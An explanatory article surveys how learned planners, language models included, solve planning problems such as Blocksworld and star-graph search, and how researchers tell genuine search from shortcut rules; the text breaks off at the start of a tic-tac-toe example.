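# Heuristic Shortcuts in Learned Planners and Where They Fail

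## Planning, complete search and shortcuts

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Routing a delivery fleet, scheduling a rover's day on Mars and solving a box-pushing puzzle are all planning problems. For decades, most programs that solved them used search algorithms, which systematically try possible sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. More recently, researchers have given the same problems to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and not programmed to search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the best of these learned planners now compete with the search programs.

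A network may reach a correct plan by working out where several actions would lead and comparing the results, or by applying a rule of thumb that happens to suit the problems it saw in training. On familiar problems, nobody can distinguish the two methods from the answers alone, but on unfamiliar ones the rule of thumb may fail completely. Distinguishing them requires precise terms, most of which are older than language models.

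### What a planning problem is

The usual definition, as Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, give it, starts from facts. A state is a finite set of facts, such as "C is on A". An action *o* comes with three lists: the preconditions pre(*o*), which must hold before the action is possible; the add list add(*o*), the facts the action makes true; and the delete list del(*o*), the facts it makes false. Taking action *o* in state *S* gives

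Result(*S*, *o*) = (*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*), provided pre(*o*) ⊆ *S*,

and is undefined otherwise. A planning problem is then a set of actions, a starting state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state containing all the goal facts.

The standard toy example is Blocksworld. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that it has little direct practical significance, but planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s because it is so clear. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, state the rules. Each cubical block sits on one other block or on a table large enough to hold all the blocks. A move takes one clear block (one with nothing on top) and puts it on the table or on another clear block. Other versions split each move into two actions. In Nau's *Planning with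 Control Rules* (2017), a crane first picks a block up and then puts it down, so three moves in the older version become six actions.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed for a planning competition. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of facts and the actions, and the problem lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is the action of moving a block from one block to another:

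```
(:action move-block-to-block
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to - block)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on ?x ?from) (clear ?to)
                     (not (= ?x ?to)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?to) (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?x ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what is possible in it. They deliberately left out "advice", meaning any hint about which action to use when, so whatever makes a planner fast has to come from the planner itself.

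### What counts as solving it

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write small programs that pick one action at a time, and they blocked any action that was illegal in the current state. Such a program returns a plan only when it reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is correct. But it may run forever without reaching the goal of a solvable problem, so it is sound but not complete. A language model that writes out a plan directly guarantees neither property, which is why Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate program.

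Planning tasks also differ in how good the plan has to be. In satisficing planning, any correct plan will do. Optimal planning requires the best plan, which in Blocksworld means the shortest, and this can be much harder. Gupta and Nau showed that finding some plan in Blocksworld takes time proportional to the size of the problem, while finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

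Planning in general is harder still. Hoffmann and Nebel note that even its simplest form is PSPACE-complete, that is, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The difficulty comes from the number of states. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and ten blocks have about 59 million. Yet Hoffmann and Nebel also observed that almost none of the benchmark domains of their day was particularly hard, because in nearly all of them a method that exploited the domain's structure could find some plan in polynomial time. Shortcuts can work because the problems people set are far easier than the worst problems the planning language can express.

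### Two meanings of "heuristic"

In planning research, a heuristic is a function *h* that takes a state and estimates its distance to the goal. A search uses it to choose which states to examine first. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman, 2026) describes greedy best-first search as the dominant heuristic search algorithm for satisficing planning. The algorithm keeps a queue of states, which at first holds only the starting state. It removes the state with the lowest *h*, generates every state reachable from it by one legal action, and stops if one of these meets the goal. Otherwise it adds the states it has not seen before to the queue and repeats the process.

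A bad estimate delays a state in the queue but doesn't remove it. So if the number of states is finite and *h* never rules a state out, the search will eventually get to every reachable state, which makes it complete however poor the estimates are. But a poor heuristic function makes the search take longer, and in practice it can run out of time or memory. Vernik and colleagues gave greedy best-first search ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem, and tested ten heuristic functions for each domain. With the best function for each domain, it solved 302 of 400 problems. A planner's failure on a big problem therefore doesn't prove that it wasn't searching.

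In everyday speech and much of psychology, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that people use *instead of* working through the possibilities. "Shortcut" is the less ambiguous word for this. In machine learning, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For a planner, a shortcut is a rule that replaces search and gives right answers only on some of the problems the task allows.

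The same information can serve as a search heuristic or as a shortcut. One example is the number of unmet goal facts, the simplest heuristic function in *FFRob* (2016), a paper on robot planning. *FFRob* rates this count an exceptionally poor estimate of the remaining cost, since a single goal fact may need many actions. In a greedy best-first search, the poor estimate only slows the search. A planner that instead always takes the action leaving the fewest goal facts unmet, and never goes back, is myopic because it judges each action by its immediate result. If that choice is wrong, the planner has no queue of alternatives to return to.

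Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000, uses the same heuristic function, a much better one than the goal count, in two kinds of search. It begins with enforced hill-climbing, which looks for the nearest state to the current one with a strictly better estimate, adds the path there to the plan, and never reverses that decision. This can fail if the path leads to a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. FF then starts over with a complete greedy best-first search.

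Hoffmann and Nebel proved that FF's hill-climbing always succeeds on problems without dead ends. They also proved that deciding whether a problem has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general test is known for whether hill-climbing is safe to use. FF therefore tries it without knowing in advance whether it will succeed.

### The Sussman anomaly

Counting goals goes wrong on a famous three-block problem in Blocksworld. Block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Gupta and Nau credit the problem to Allen Brown, but it is named after Gerald Sussman, whose thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, made it well known. The thesis describes HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures labelled by the type of problem they suited and wrote a new one when none fitted.

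At the start neither goal fact holds, and there are three legal moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. Only the last meets a goal, so a planner that maximises the number of goals met puts B on C. The blocks now form a single tower with B at the top and A at the bottom. The only legal move is to take B off again, which undoes the one goal achieved. The planner is stuck, and if it has to move, it will alternate between these two states indefinitely.

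| Step | Goal-counting rule | Goals met | Shortest plan | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | B onto C | 1 | C to the table | 0 |
| 2 | stuck | 1 | B onto C | 1 |
| 3 | | | A onto B | 2 |

The minimum is three moves, because A and B must each move to their goal positions and C must come off A. The first move, taking C off A, does not change the count. Starting with the other goal is no better. Gupta and Nau point out that a planner that first clears A and puts it on B must then take A off again to get B onto C.

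Greedy best-first search with the same count avoids this problem. It also looks at B on C first, but the only state it can reach from there is the starting state, which it has already seen. It then turns to the next state in the queue and soon finds the three-move plan. If FF's hill-climbing used this count, it would commit to B on C, search onwards from there, and finish with a five-move plan.

Gupta and Nau give a simple rule that solves the anomaly in three moves without search. It relies on a better cue, counting a block as in place only if everything underneath it is also in place. Putting B on C while C is still on A therefore makes no progress, so the rule starts by moving C to the table. The rule finds shortest plans except when blocks are in each other's way and the planner must choose which to put aside on the table. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, the most attractive choice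 resolves three such conflicts at once but leads to a plan of at least 16 moves when 15 are enough.

### A rule that works until the table is full

A cruder rule, which never gets stuck in ordinary Blocksworld, is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. It needs at most two moves per block, and it happens to produce the shortest plan on the Sussman anomaly. Google's Gemini models often seem to follow this rule, based on the written reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues inspected.

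The rule can add many unnecessary moves. Suppose ten blocks stand in one tower and the goal is the same tower with the top block on the table. One move is enough, but the rule takes nine to dismantle the tower and eight to rebuild the lower nine blocks, 17 in all. This is acceptable if any correct plan will do, and the rule is then as complete as any search, but it is a shortcut that works badly here if the task is to find the shortest plan.

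The rule also depends on the size of the table. If the Sussman anomaly had a fourth block, D, standing on the table, and the table had room for only three blocks, the rule would fail at its first step because A, B and D would leave no space for C. The problem would still be easy to solve by moving C onto D, B onto C, and then A onto B. Gupta and Nau treat limited tables as a separate version of Blocksworld that requires different algorithms. If the table has room for three or more stacks, a plan nearly always exists and is easy to find by using stacks as temporary storage. If it has room for only two, a planner can only move blocks from one stack to the other, and many goals cannot be reached by any method.

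Whether "everything on the table first" is a reliable algorithm or a fragile shortcut depends on which problems the planner will face and what counts as a solution.

### Changing the problems

Distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model is trained on and those it is tested on. For planners, it helps to separate two kinds.

A surface change alters the names or wording of a planning problem but not its states, actions or solutions. For example, the Sussman anomaly remains the same problem if its blocks are named with random strings instead of A, B and C, and "on" is replaced with a nonsense word. A search program returns the same plan with the names swapped, but a language model may not, because it learned from text in which "block" and "stack" carry meaning.

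A structural change alters the problem itself, for example by using forty blocks instead of four or limiting the table to three places. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat planning for more objects than the training problems contained as out-of-distribution learning. But structural changes differ greatly in which weaknesses they expose. A planner that first puts every block on the table will handle forty blocks easily but fail on the small table, so a test that only adds blocks would not reveal the problem.

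A problem is misleading for a planner when the planner's shortcut favours the wrong choice. The Sussman anomaly is misleading for a planner that counts goals, but harmless for one that starts by clearing everything onto the table. The reverse is true of the ten-block tower, at least if short plans matter, because the goal counter solves it in one move while the other planner unstacks the tower first. Whether a problem is misleading depends on the shortcut, so an experimenter who wants to build a misleading problem must first guess which shortcut the model is using.

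### Telling search from a shortcut

If a language model does search, it could do so within a forward pass or in its reasoning trace. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. Nothing is written down during that run, so any look-ahead has to happen in the network's internal activity. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. There it can list states, try a move and back up if the move leads nowhere, much as a search algorithm does with its queue.

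The most direct evidence is behaviour on new kinds of problems. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate why the problems must be new in kind. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the pictures equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. New pictures made in the same way could not show which of these rules it had learned. When they moved the shapes around, performance fell to chance, because the network had learned location.

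Behaviour is limited evidence of whether a planner is searching. A planner may pass a new test by using a better shortcut than the one the test was designed to catch, and it may fail because a real search ran out of memory or time. The pattern of failures is more informative than the score. A search that is short of memory or time should struggle more as the number of states to examine grows. A planner that counts goals is sensitive to the order of the blocks, so it will fail on three blocks in the wrong order but may succeed on thirty in a favourable one.

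Measurements inside the network are a second source of evidence. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) covers work on two-step questions, where the first step produces an intermediate item that the question never names. Researchers can find a representation of this item in the model's internal activity when the model takes both steps, but not when it takes a shortcut from question to answer. In Blocksworld, the equivalent would be a representation of the state after the first move, with C on the table, while the model is still choosing that move. Finding one would be good evidence of look-ahead, though a network can also carry information that doesn't affect its choice.

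That gap is why researchers use interventions, changing something and checking whether the answer changes too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a case from animal research in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, but lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies the same logic to reasoning traces. It defines a trace as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes the check while a hint or loophole is present and fails once it is removed. Researchers can also intervene inside the network, by altering the representation of a future state and checking whether the chosen action changes to match. Removing a cue from the input is much easier, but it only shows that the answer depended on the cue. A model that fails without the cue may have no other method, or may have one that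 is too weak for the problem.

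## Shortcuts and search inside the network

When a language model answers without a reasoning trace, it must do any look-ahead within the forward pass. Blocksworld is poorly suited to measuring this look-ahead because a partial rule often finds a good first move. Researchers have mostly used graphs instead, with nodes for states and arrows for actions. An experimenter can arrange the arrows so that only look-ahead reveals the right first step.

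### Star graphs and the copying cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task that much of this work uses. Several paths of equal length lead outwards from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. Here is a small example with start 7 and goal 8:

```
7 → 2 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 1 → 8
7 → 3 → 6 → 0
```

The network receives the nine arrows in random order, then the start and the goal, and must write out the path 7, 5, 1, 8. Three arrows leave node 7, and nothing near it shows which one to follow. Tracing the path backwards from 8 avoids any wrong turns, because the only arrow into 8 comes from 1 and the only arrow into 1 comes from 5.

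Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, still failed at this, and so did Mamba, a rival design. They failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on, so distribution shift was not the cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard way of training a language model, in which the network predicts each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. When it is learning to output 1, its input already contains the 5, so it only has to find the arrow that starts at 5 and copy the other end. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

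Copying works for every node except the one straight after the start, where there are three arrows to choose from. Learning to predict the later nodes might have taught the network to work out the whole path, but copying already gets them right. Only the first node is left to teach the network to plan, and that isn't enough. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that the network memorises the first step of each training graph, and that on a new graph it picks a random neighbour of the start and correctly follows the path from there, usually the wrong one, to its end.

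A more familiar complaint about language models is that small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 86%. A program that checks each step and backs up could repair these errors. But if the network guesses its first step, the program could correct it only by trying the branches one after another, so the program would be doing the search instead of the network.

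Removing the opportunity to copy helps, as expected if copying causes the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with dummies, which left nothing to copy, and in some settings the networks then learned the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports experiments that changed the graph instead. Ordinary next-token training stayed at chance (50%) on a two-branch star. The same training began to work on binary trees, which are more complicated but were easier to learn because the earlier nodes of the answer no longer reveal the next one.

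Changing what the network has to predict also helps. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on star graphs with five branches of length five, while ordinary next-token training failed. So transformers can represent a solution to these problems, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

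It also matters whether training graphs repeat, because memorising the first step is useless if no graph comes up twice. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that Bachmann and Nagarajan used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas some later researchers generated new ones for every batch. Teoh and Tomar's group consider the fixed set the harder test and attribute a gap between published results to this difference.

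### Training graphs that leave no shortcut

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, generated fresh graphs throughout training, 883 million of them for their main comparison. The graphs had up to 41 nodes and no loops, and the network had to name the next node on a path from start to goal. They measured the difficulty of a graph by its look-ahead:

L = min( |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| )

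Here |P| is the length of P, the path to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the other paths from the start, which share only that point with P. The formula takes the smaller of two numbers because a planner can settle the choice either by finding the goal or by ruling out every other path. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, two steps of look-ahead are enough.

Saparov and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on different kinds of graphs. The "naive" graphs had arrows placed at random. Nearly all of these required a look-ahead of only one or two, and larger values became exponentially rarer. The "star" graphs varied in the number and length of their branches. For the "balanced" graphs, they made every look-ahead up to 20 equally common and arranged the arrows so that rules of thumb would not help.

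The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy even at a look-ahead of five, although its training data included graphs with that look-ahead. The star-trained network did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types. The networks shared the same architecture, so whether they learned to search depended on the graphs they were trained on. Testing on more random graphs would have overstated the naive-trained network's ability to search, since hardly any of them need a deep search.

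Saparov and colleagues examined attention, which moves information between token positions in a transformer, to find out what the successful networks computed. They switched off or strengthened one attention link at a time and kept the links that affected the answer. Then they altered node names and positions in the input to see what information each link depended on. From this they reconstructed the computation separately for each of 2,000 graphs.

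In almost all cases where a network had learned the task, the reconstruction matched a procedure that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. The network stores, at each node's position, a set of nodes reachable from there. Take a chain of arrows 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. At first, node 1's set contains only 2, and node 2's set contains only 3. The next layer merges these, so node 1's set contains 2 and 3. In the same layer, node 3's set grows to include 4 and 5. Merging that set into node 1's then extends node 1's reach to four steps. Every node does this at once, so the reach can double with each layer. Because the network explores from every node in parallel, it has no heuristic function and no queue like the one in greedy best-first search. It could also run the same procedure backwards, storing the nodes that lead *to* each node. The method found no such procedure in an untrained network,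 which is some reassurance that the researchers weren't reading it into the data.

This is real search, but only to a limited depth. A network trained on balanced graphs with a look-ahead of up to 12 could solve graphs with a look-ahead of 13 or 14, but none beyond that. Six layers could reach much further if each one doubled the distance searched. But the network often merged smaller sets than it could have, and training didn't discourage this because the network had more layers than it needed. Strictly speaking, the method is still a shortcut because it fails on deeper graphs, but the depth at which it fails is predictable, which makes it a much better shortcut than copying.

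Larger graphs were a harder problem. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, and the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Increasing the size of the networks did not solve this. On graphs of 31 nodes, bigger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but there was no clear relation between network size and the training needed for a full solution. All these networks are far smaller than a commercial language model, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

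### How many steps models discover on their own

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks failed completely, while Saparov and colleagues found near-perfect search many steps deep. In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis thought the mix of depths in training explained the difference. A network trained on easy and hard graphs together can learn to look one step ahead, then reuse that operation to look two steps ahead, and so on. Their test removed the mix by training each model on star graphs of only one depth.

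The models had to name only the first node on the correct branch. They couldn't copy from later nodes, since the answer contains none, but they also got no partial credit, because training rewards only a fully correct hidden computation. Depth means the number of nodes on each branch after the start, so the example above has depth three. Xu and colleagues skipped depth two, where the node next to the goal is already the answer.

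They tested stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Guessing does better when there are fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score, with *k* for the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as planning at a given depth if it beat chance for at least one number of branches, at a significance level of one in 100,000. This standard is generous because a model can meet it and still get many graphs wrong.

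| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters and the largest Qwen models have 32 billion, so a roughly 20,000-fold increase in size added two steps. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model of March 2026, did better, reaching seven steps. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it, so seven is a lower bound on what it might reach with training.

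The network first learned to name a random neighbour of the start, as in the earlier star experiments, and this brought its accuracy up to chance. Accuracy on new graphs then either jumped abruptly to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the network memorised its training graphs. Giving the small transformer more layers (up to 32), more attention heads or more width did not get it past depth three.

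With ten branches, the small transformer failed in a different way, because it never learned even to name a neighbour. The fine-tuned language models did learn this, so scale helped much more with the width of a problem than with its depth.

Success was uneven near the limit of what the models could solve. Qwen 3 32B solved depth five almost perfectly with four or five branches but was at chance with two, three or ten. If the network were running out of capacity, we would expect it to do best on the smallest graphs. The pattern looks more like the result of training that only sometimes finds the strategy.

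The models' performance after training supports this. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never did better than chance, yet models trained on depth five did better than chance at those same depths. The stated limit is eight steps, although the detailed results show GPT-4o above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would make the limit nine. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, the models solved graphs of depth twenty after only 20 training updates. The researchers could then gradually remove the written steps, and the models kept part of the skill. Without writing anything down, the small transformer ended up planning perfectly at depth six on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it could reach on its own.

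When graphs were too deep for the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it. A network that traces back from the goal and stops too early would make this mistake, unlike one that guesses a neighbour. In the small transformer, Xu and colleagues also found attention concentrated on the arrows of the correct branch. This is weaker evidence, because attention patterns show where information comes from but not what the network does with it.

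The earlier studies therefore do not contradict each other. Transformers can carry out a search many steps deep, and they can learn it gradually when the training problems range from easy to hard. Without easier problems, training has to find the complete strategy at once, which fails when the search is longer than a few steps. Ordinary language-model training matches neither of these extremes. Most problems people write about have easier related problems, as well as local clues that a perfectly symmetrical star graph lacks. The limit of five or seven steps was measured on star graphs and should not be read as a general limit on what language models can work out without writing down the steps.

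### A proof that transformers can learn to search

Ma and Sojoudi's *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026) proves theorems about both what a transformer can represent and what it will learn in training. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

On the first half, they show that for any number of layers *k* ≥ 3 there is a transformer that can test, before each move, which options lead to the goal within a total of

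1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps. Six layers give 9 steps and eight layers give 33, because each extra layer doubles the reach, as in path merging. But this is a statement about what exists. Ma and Sojoudi constructed the weights themselves, for a network whose width grows with the number of nodes. The eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained was built differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it discovered three steps.

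The theorem about learning concerns a different task, depth-first search written out as text with one node per token. At each step, the search moves to an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, goes back to the node it came from. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this rule by gradient descent (idealised as having infinitely small steps) and will then apply it correctly to every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops and dead ends.

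The conditions are strict:

- The first layer is fixed in advance, and in the second layer only the weights that decide where attention goes can change.
- All training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead-end neighbours, with the node names shuffled in every possible way.
- The starting weights are small and follow a particular pattern. From a completely uniform start, the part of the network responsible for going back may never switch on.

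Surprisingly, one shape of graph is enough. Shuffling the names forces the network to rely on relations between nodes, and those relations are the same in every graph. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the network eventually made the right choice in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that deep hidden look-ahead is possible and that written search is learnable, but they do not prove that training will produce hidden look-ahead. Each written step provides its own training signal, which hidden search lacks. The theorem therefore does not remove the limit that Xu and colleagues found.

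### One network, trained to cheat or to search

A network can also work in a way that falls between hidden and written steps. It runs several times in a row and passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, from one run to the next without turning it into words. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of one four-layer network on statements of the form "A is B". The network had to determine which of two candidates a given starting item leads to. Training problems needed three to six steps, and test problems needed up to twelve.

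Most versions did well on the training range, but their results differed widely on longer chains. The two that passed on their internal state did best. The version that answered directly and the one given meaningless filler tokens for extra computation did much worse, and the version that wrote out its steps did worst.

Cheng and Zhang tried to build graphs with no superficial clues, but correct candidates still tended to have fewer arrows pointing at them. To test whether the models used this clue, they made pairs of problems by redirecting one or two arrows, which reversed the clue without changing the path or the right answer. Accuracy changed sharply for the direct and filler versions. The version that wrote out its steps was hardly affected, but it relied on a similar clue to choose its first step. The two versions that passed on their internal state were much less sensitive to both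 clues.

To test whether the two versions of the network were searching, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differed only in a swap of two arrows at a chosen depth, which reversed the answer. They then copied the internal state from a run on one graph into a run on the other. If the network searches step by step, its early states should already reflect a swap near the start, but only its later states should reflect a deep one. They found this pattern clearly in the version that had to answer from its internal states alone, and less clearly in the version that could also look back at the question. With eight-step chains and a swap at depth four, copying the state raised the share of swapped answers by up to 70 percentage points.

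On the training range, the filler version scored almost as well as the two that passed on their internal state, even though it relied heavily on a superficial clue. Cheng and Zhang had tried to keep that clue out, so its presence shows how much the experiments of Saparov and colleagues depend on their training data being balanced.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Results from small networks trained on artificial graphs are weak evidence of what a language model does after training on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest of them Llama 3 70B, solve short arithmetic problems like "226 − 68 =". Arithmetic isn't planning, but it raises the same question of whether a model uses a general procedure or rules that each cover only some cases.

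Nikankin and colleagues mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from another problem, and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of all the answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain interval. An answer such as 158 becomes the most likely because many neurons each raise its probability a little, though none singles it out. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

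The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. On problems the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched at least as many rules as the ones it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

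Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also note that these models process a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to use the column-by-column method taught in school, so a model that processes single digits might work differently. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

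If a network planned using hundreds of overlapping rules, they would be harder to expose than the goal-counting rule that fails on the Sussman anomaly, because there may be no single kind of problem that defeats them all. Removing one clue would then cause only a modest drop in performance, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence of search.

### A Sokoban network that stores its plan

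The clearest evidence that learned planners can do more than follow shortcuts comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the inner workings of a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, so it applies the same layers repeatedly before each move and carries its internal state forward.

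That state consists of 96 "channels", each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of them map future moves. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The whole plan can be read from these channels before the first push.

The network builds its plan from short pieces of path that appear next to the boxes and the targets. With each repetition, the pieces grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that an alternative can replace it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network doesn't store path lengths, but it tends to choose short paths because they join up sooner.

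Several interventions support this. Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. When they edited the values for box movements, the network made the alternative move they had chosen 86% of the time. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

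Earlier researchers had studied the same kind of network with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activity. A probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons, because it also uses activity that accompanies the plan but doesn't cause it. When researchers used the earlier probe for the player's movements to change the network's next action, they succeeded in only 21% of cases, compared with 53% for the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified. Taufeeque and colleagues' method, working out the mechanism from the weights, gives an explanation that holds for every input, but it takes enormous effort even for a small network. Of the 96 channels, 21 still have no clear interpretation.

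This network plans by any reasonable standard, although its search is not guaranteed to be complete. It also had two advantages that a language model lacks during a forward pass. It was trained on a single game that requires planning, and its design repeats its computation.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of look-ahead in language models comes from poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity and inserted activity representing another word, the line ended differently. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the inserted word appeared in 70% of 25 poems.

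*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Finding the future word with a probe is not enough to show planning, because a model's future output can be predictable without any planning, as when it outputs 0, 2, 4, 6.

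Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires planning one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next. Among Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. They found activity representing "accountant" when the model chose the article. Switching it off made the model worse at producing "an", and multiplying it by five corrected many failures in the medium-sized models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

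When writing couplets, the same models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), however, reports both forward and backward planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. That study looked for the influence of a whole family of rhymes, whereas Hanna and Ameisen traced individual planned words, so the two groups measured slightly different things.

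Ma and Rui (2026) show why the choice of method matters in *Where's the Plan?*, which tested 14 open models with both probes and patching. In the largest models of all three families they studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme often, in 67% of cases. No other model exceeded 7%, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the others switched only when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the last word of the first line. Those models can refer back to that word when they need a rhyme, which doesn't require a plan.

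The experiment is small, with five pairs of poems and 20 samples for each. Patching can also mislead, because, as Ma and Rui note, inserted activity might influence the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Jacopin had a related problem with two smaller models. In April 2026, Jacopin first reported a "planning site" like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but corrected this in July, explaining that the effect came from the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and that the line break had no effect.

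Even the models that plan a rhyme plan only one target word and a handful of words leading up to it, and many different lines would work. None of these experiments required a model to reject an attractive word because it would lead to a dead end several words later. A planner must reject an attractive move for this kind of reason at its first step to solve the Sussman anomaly.

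## Search written out in reasoning traces

On star graphs, hidden look-ahead reached only a few steps, while models that wrote their steps down went much further. But a trace may read like a search and still have little to do with the action that follows. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from language models trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. This position has four X's and three O's, so it is O's turn:

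```
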